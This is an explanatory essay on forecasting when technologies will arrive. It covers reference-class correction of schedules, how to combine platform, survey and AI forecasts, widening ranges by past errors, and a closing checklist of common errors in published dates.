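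The number of physical qubits required can't keep falling this fast for long. Gidney's design needs 1,399 logical qubits, each made of many physical qubits to correct errors. Even if one physical qubit could replace each logical one, the requirement would fall from 22,593 by only another factor of 16, unless the algorithm also improved. At some point, the date will depend on how fast engineers can build bigger machines.

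### Correcting a schedule for past delays

Most of the famous misses were targets or schedules: Tesla's million robotaxis, ITER's first plasma and the National Ignition Facility's deadline. Median forecasts can also be badly wrong, as RAND's fusion date and the carbon-capture forecasts were, but the Metaculus medians for self-driving cars missed by less than the companies' own dates.

Many projects run late because of an error that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. Their plans leave out problems they don't foresee, such as a failed part, a lawsuit or a supplier's bankruptcy. Promoters may also knowingly publish an optimistic schedule because a realistic one wouldn't win funding.

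Kahneman had made the mistake himself. He joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. If those finishing times were evenly spread, half of *all* the teams had finished after

7 + 3 × (50 / 60) = 9.5 years.

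Kahneman's team took eight years. The adjusted median would have been a year and a half too late, and the team's own estimate was about six years too early.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this remedy into a method called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster collects similar past projects, divides the time each one took by the time its planners had allowed, and applies those ratios to the new schedule.

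Suppose a company says at the end of 2026 that it will finish a fusion plant in eight years. In an invented set of ten similar projects, eight took 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8 times as long as planned, and the owners abandoned the other two.

| | Ratio | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's schedule | 1.0 | 8 years | end of 2034 |
| Lower quartile | 1.3 | 10.4 years | May 2037 |
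| Median | 1.7 | 13.6 years | August 2040 |
| Upper quartile | 2.8 | 22.4 years | May 2049 |

Only one of the ten projects finished on schedule, so the company's date has about a 10% chance of being met. Leaving out the two abandoned projects would lower the median ratio to 1.5 and move the median date to the end of 2038. That date is too early because it ignores the chance that the project will never be finished.

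This correction is meant for targets and schedules. A good forecaster's median already allows for delays, so multiplying it by 1.7 would count them twice.

Choosing the similar projects is hard. One expert in the 2024 quantum survey found the date difficult to estimate because there were "very few examples of successful engineering efforts" that had overcome comparable problems. For a fusion plant, we could choose nuclear power stations or large physics experiments, and the choice could move the median by years.

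### Do we remember only the late ones?

Technologies that arrive early get less attention than those that arrive late, so a list of famous misses will make forecasts look too optimistic. The questions from Metaculus and the 2022 tournament are better evidence because people wrote them before anyone knew the answers. In the questions that have resolved, Level 3 cars came earlier than forecast, while hydrogen and carbon capture did worse than forecast. These results are too few to establish a general rule about hardware.

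Forecasts for solar power erred in the opposite direction. They underestimated progress, and their errors were as large as any of the famous ones. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about a fifth of their 2010 level by 2020. At 2.6% a year, reaching that level would have taken 62 years, until about 2072. Even at 6%, it would have taken until about 2036.

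Flyvbjerg's work suggests why solar power is different. In his data, nuclear power projects cost 120% more than planned on average, and solar projects only 1% more. Factories make millions of nearly identical panels, so manufacturers can learn from each batch. Builders can install the panels in a few weeks or months, while builders of a large reactor may wait ten years to use what they learned on the last one. This difference probably affects dates as well as costs. A planner has good reason to choose a later date for a huge one-off machine, but much less reason to do so for a product that factories can improve with every batch.

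## Combining sources and stating a range

Someone planning around a technology may have several dates for it, perhaps one from a forecasting platform, one from a survey and one from market prices. Averaging them makes sense only if they are dates for the same event.

### Sorting before averaging

Public dashboards sometimes show AGI figures from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi together, or blend them into a single date. A blend of these medians, most of them from 2026, would mix four events:

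| Source | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four fairly easy tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | November 2030 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | autumn 2030, by extrapolation |
| Manifold | AGI | about the start of 2036 |

The average of the four dates is spring 2031, but it doesn't forecast any particular event. If someone finally ran the Atari test and a machine passed, that question would close and the dashboard would lose its earliest date. The average of the other three is mid-2032, so passing a test for AGI would move the dashboard's average date for AGI more than a year later.

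Two forecast dates should be combined only if it is hard to imagine one event happening years before the other. One AGI question on Manifold requires a system able to "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", but lists no tests. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that such differences in resolution criteria could explain why Manifold's dates differ from those on Metaculus. Sorting AGI forecasts by definition often leaves only one source for each event, so there is nothing to average.

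The excluded dates are still useful as checks. An easier milestone should have an earlier median than a harder one, and if it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

It also helps to check whether several figures reflect the same people's opinions. The two Metaculus questions have largely the same forecasters, and traders on Manifold's copy of a Metaculus question can look up the original forecast. Weighting all three figures equally may therefore give one group's opinion too much influence on the average.

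### Two ways to average two curves

Suppose a forecasting platform and a survey of roboticists both forecast, at the end of 2026, when a robot will be able to rewire a house unaided, and both use the same resolution criteria. Each year given here means the end of that year. The first way to combine the forecasts is to average their two dates at each probability.

| Probability | Platform | Survey | Average date |
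|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2048 | 2040 |
| 75% | 2036 | 2060 | 2048 |

The second method is to average the probabilities at each date:

| By the end of | Platform | Survey | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 2032 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 2038 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2050 | 96% | 54% | 75% |

Averaging dates gives a median of 2040 and a quartile range of 13 years, from 2035 to 2048. Averaging probabilities gives a median of 2038 and a quartile range of about 18.5 years, from mid-2032 to the end of 2050.

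The 13-year width is the average of the platform's 6-year range and the survey's 20-year range. It would still be 13 years if the roboticists had put every date a century later, but the averaged range would then run from 2085 to 2098, when both groups would have thought the robot very unlikely to arrive.

Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for the variance, which measures how spread out a forecast is:

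variance of the combined forecast = average of the separate variances + variance of the separate means

Their example has two forecasts of the number of cases in an epidemic. One is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the case numbers at each probability gives a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging the probabilities gives

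√((10² + 5²) / 2 + 10²) ≈ 12.7,

where the final 10² comes from the distance of each forecast's centre from their shared average of 110.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging probabilities or averaging values is more accurate. Taylor and Meng (2023) review the evidence in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. When well-calibrated sources disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a range that is too wide. Averaging values did better in surveys of professional economic forecasters. But in studies of expert judgment in many fields, averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate, because averaging values gave ranges that were too narrow. Results for electricity prices were mixed. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that uses past data to set the balance between the two methods, but hardly anyone has enough scored forecasts of technology dates to do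 this.

Without such data, Howerton and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities if each source describes a future that could happen, because the disagreement is then part of the uncertainty. If the sources are instead noisy measurements of a single view, the disagreement is error, and they recommend averaging dates to cancel it.

A platform and a survey usually differ because their members have different ideas about how hard the problem is, so averaging probabilities is the better default. The wider range this produces also helps when the forecasters in each group are overconfident, as the AI researchers in the 2016 survey were about several milestones they thought nearly certain within ten years. The gap between the 2040 and 2057 dates for HLMI is closer to noise, because it came from asking similar people the same question in two ways. Averaging the dates is more defensible there,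 though quoting both is clearer.

When a source gives some chance that the technology will never arrive, it is better to average probabilities than dates. If the platform gives a 2% chance that the robot won't exist by 2100 and the roboticists give 14%, the average is 8%. But the roboticists' survey reaches only 86% by 2100, so it has no 90% date to average with the platform's.

With five or more sources, one extreme curve can stretch the average a long way. Howerton and colleagues discuss trimming, which leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and averages the rest. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, drops extreme views and then takes the geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Trimming two curves would leave nothing to average, and taking their geometric mean gives a quartile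 range of about 14 years for the robot, nearly as narrow as the range from averaging the dates.

### Whom to weight

Weighting sources equally is hard to improve on without a long track record for each one. Some of the best evidence on technology forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

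Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between participants did. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, enough to move from the middle of the field to ahead of roughly 84% of it. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile, so there is a case for giving a public poll less weight than a panel.

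Experts and superforecasters had similar overall scores, but on AI the experts gave a higher probability to what happened. That might justify giving experts more weight on AI dates, but only a little more, because the AI results mostly reflect a single surprise.

A trend line is worth including among the sources, since even the median of the tournament's forecasts didn't beat one. The Forecasting Research Institute has since had some success with this method. ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasting systems, showed them gaining on superforecasters. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended that trend and predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% range of January 2026 to November 2027. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date and well inside the range.

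In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate short-run forecasters therefore held no distinctive view that a reader could adopt for 2050. Nobody knows yet whether they will also be more accurate about the distant future. The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a first test, at a horizon of about eight years.

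### AI forecasting systems

A planner can ask an AI system a question in exactly the wording they need, which avoids mismatched definitions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two systems may well have used similar language models and read the same web pages, and the forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

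On short questions, these systems are now about as good as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. In Metaculus's contest between bots and professional forecasters, the professionals won by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

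Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

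A more serious difficulty in combining sources is that the AI forecast may largely repeat a market price. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and shows entrants the current price or forecast for each. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against those figures. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the figures they had started from and none was demonstrably better. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the figures and 68.1 with them. Repeating the figures unchanged would have scored about 71.

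Superforecasters saw the same figures and didn't clearly beat them either. But a planner who averages Kalshi's price with a forecast from a system that has read that price gives Kalshi most of the weight. To avoid this, the planner can ask the system to leave out prediction markets, or can check its list of sources, and can otherwise treat the two as one source.

Hardly any of this evidence covers forecasts made years ahead. The human forecasts in ForecastBench date from July 2024, so none can have been made much more than two years before its outcome. Scoring a current model on questions from 2016 would be quicker, but its training data includes what happened afterward. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' analyses and other research, reports that models can't convincingly answer as if they lacked information they were trained on, and casts doubt on claims of superhuman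 accuracy that rest on past questions.

Forecasters seem to predict AI milestones poorly even at short range. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Alexander also reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Many technology dates are conditional, such as "if AGI arrives before 2100, when?", so it is safer to ask an AI system for the overall probability of arrival by each date.

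For now, an AI forecast of a date ten years away is easy to get and deserves about as much weight as one well-read generalist's forecast. It deserves less if it relies on sources already in the average.

### Widening a range by past errors

If a source has dated milestones before, its record can show whether its ranges are wide enough. As in reference-class forecasting, we divide the time each milestone took by the forecast time, which we measure to the source's median date. Ratios are fairer than errors in years because a three-year error is a bigger mistake on a five-year forecast than on a thirty-year one.

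Here is an invented record for the platform that forecast the house-wiring robot:

| Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 |
| 10 years | 3 years | 0.3 |
| 6 years | 3 years | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 9 years | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 11 years | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 9 years | 1.8 |
| 5 years | still open after 11 | over 2.2 |
| 4 years | still open after 12 | over 3.0 |

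The median ratio is 1.0, halfway between 0.9 and 1.1, so there is no reason to move the platform's dates earlier or later. The lower quartile is 0.4, halfway between the second and third ratios, and the upper quartile is at least 2.0.

The platform's median date for the robot is the end of 2032, six years away. Multiplying six years by 0.4 and 2.0 gives 2.4 and 12 years, so the quartile range becomes spring 2029 to the end of 2038 or later, wider than the platform's range of 2030 to 2036.

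The old medians could have been accurate even though the ratios vary widely. If milestones have a constant hazard rate, a forecaster whose medians are exactly right will get ratios with quartiles of 0.42 and 2, almost the same as those in this table. The ranges, however, were too narrow. The platform's range for the robot runs from 0.67 to 1.67 times the median wait. If its earlier ranges had the same proportions, only two of the eight outcomes fell inside them, when about four should have.

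Even that could be bad luck, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have two or fewer of eight outcomes fall within range about 14% of the time. Eight cases provide very little information about where the true quartiles are. There is an 87% chance the true lower quartile lies between the smallest ratio and the fifth-smallest, or from 0.2 to 1.1. For the robot, that range runs from early 2028 to August 2033, and the later date is after the median. If several of the eight milestones depended on the same breakthrough, the record is even weaker evidence.

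Leaving out the two open questions would distort the forecast more than the small sample does, because they are the platform's two worst misses. The remaining six ratios have a median of 0.7 and quartiles of 0.3 and 1.1. Applying them to the robot would make the planner more confident, moving the median earlier, to March 2031, and narrowing the range to less than five years, from October 2028 to August 2033.

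Forecasting records also get worse as more milestones run late. When Alexander graded the AI researchers' 2016 forecasts in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than their median dates and six later, and only one fell outside the 90% limits. By 2026, at least four milestones had probably missed their 90% dates. Correction ratios from one field may also be useless in another. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in clean energy, so a correction based on AI benchmarks would have made their carbon-capture forecasts worse.

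With fewer than about 20 unrelated cases, I would use past errors to widen a range but not to move the median.

### Stating the result

Stretching the rest of the platform's curve in the same proportions, and averaging its probabilities with the survey's again, puts the robot's median in early 2040 and its quartile range at early 2032 to autumn 2053. A full statement of that forecast might read:

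There is an even chance that by early 2040 someone will have publicly demonstrated a robot that rewires a three-bedroom house without human help and passes an official safety inspection. The quartile range is early 2032 to autumn 2053, and there is an 8% chance that nobody will have done this by the end of 2100. We averaged the probabilities from a forecasting platform and a survey of roboticists at each date, giving the two sources equal weight. We read the platform on 31 December 2026, and the roboticists answered in November 2026. Before averaging, we widened the platform's range to match its errors on eight earlier milestones, two of which are still open. We made no other corrections.

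This takes five sentences, and a newspaper will probably print only "2040". But anyone who wants to check or update the date can do so, which is rarely true of the dates in circulation. These are the errors to look for in other people's statements:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The date is for a different event | The statement gives a name such as "AGI" but no resolution criteria |
| The date blends several events | It credits two or more platforms with a single year |
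| The date holds only if the milestone happens | The source's question contains "if", or the source gives a separate chance of "never" |
| The forecast is old | There is a publication date but no date for the answers or prices |
| An average stands in for a median | The source calls it the "expected" or "mean" year |
| The median is an extrapolation | It falls after the last deadline or the last year in the question |
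| The quartile range passes for the limits of what is possible | The statement says "between 2028 and 2036" without a probability |
| A company's target passes for a forecast | The people building the technology supplied the date, with no chance of missing it |
| Sources that copy each other pass for independent ones | Their figures nearly match, and one group could see the other's |
| The accuracy record leaves out late milestones | It gives a hit rate or an average error but no count of open questions |
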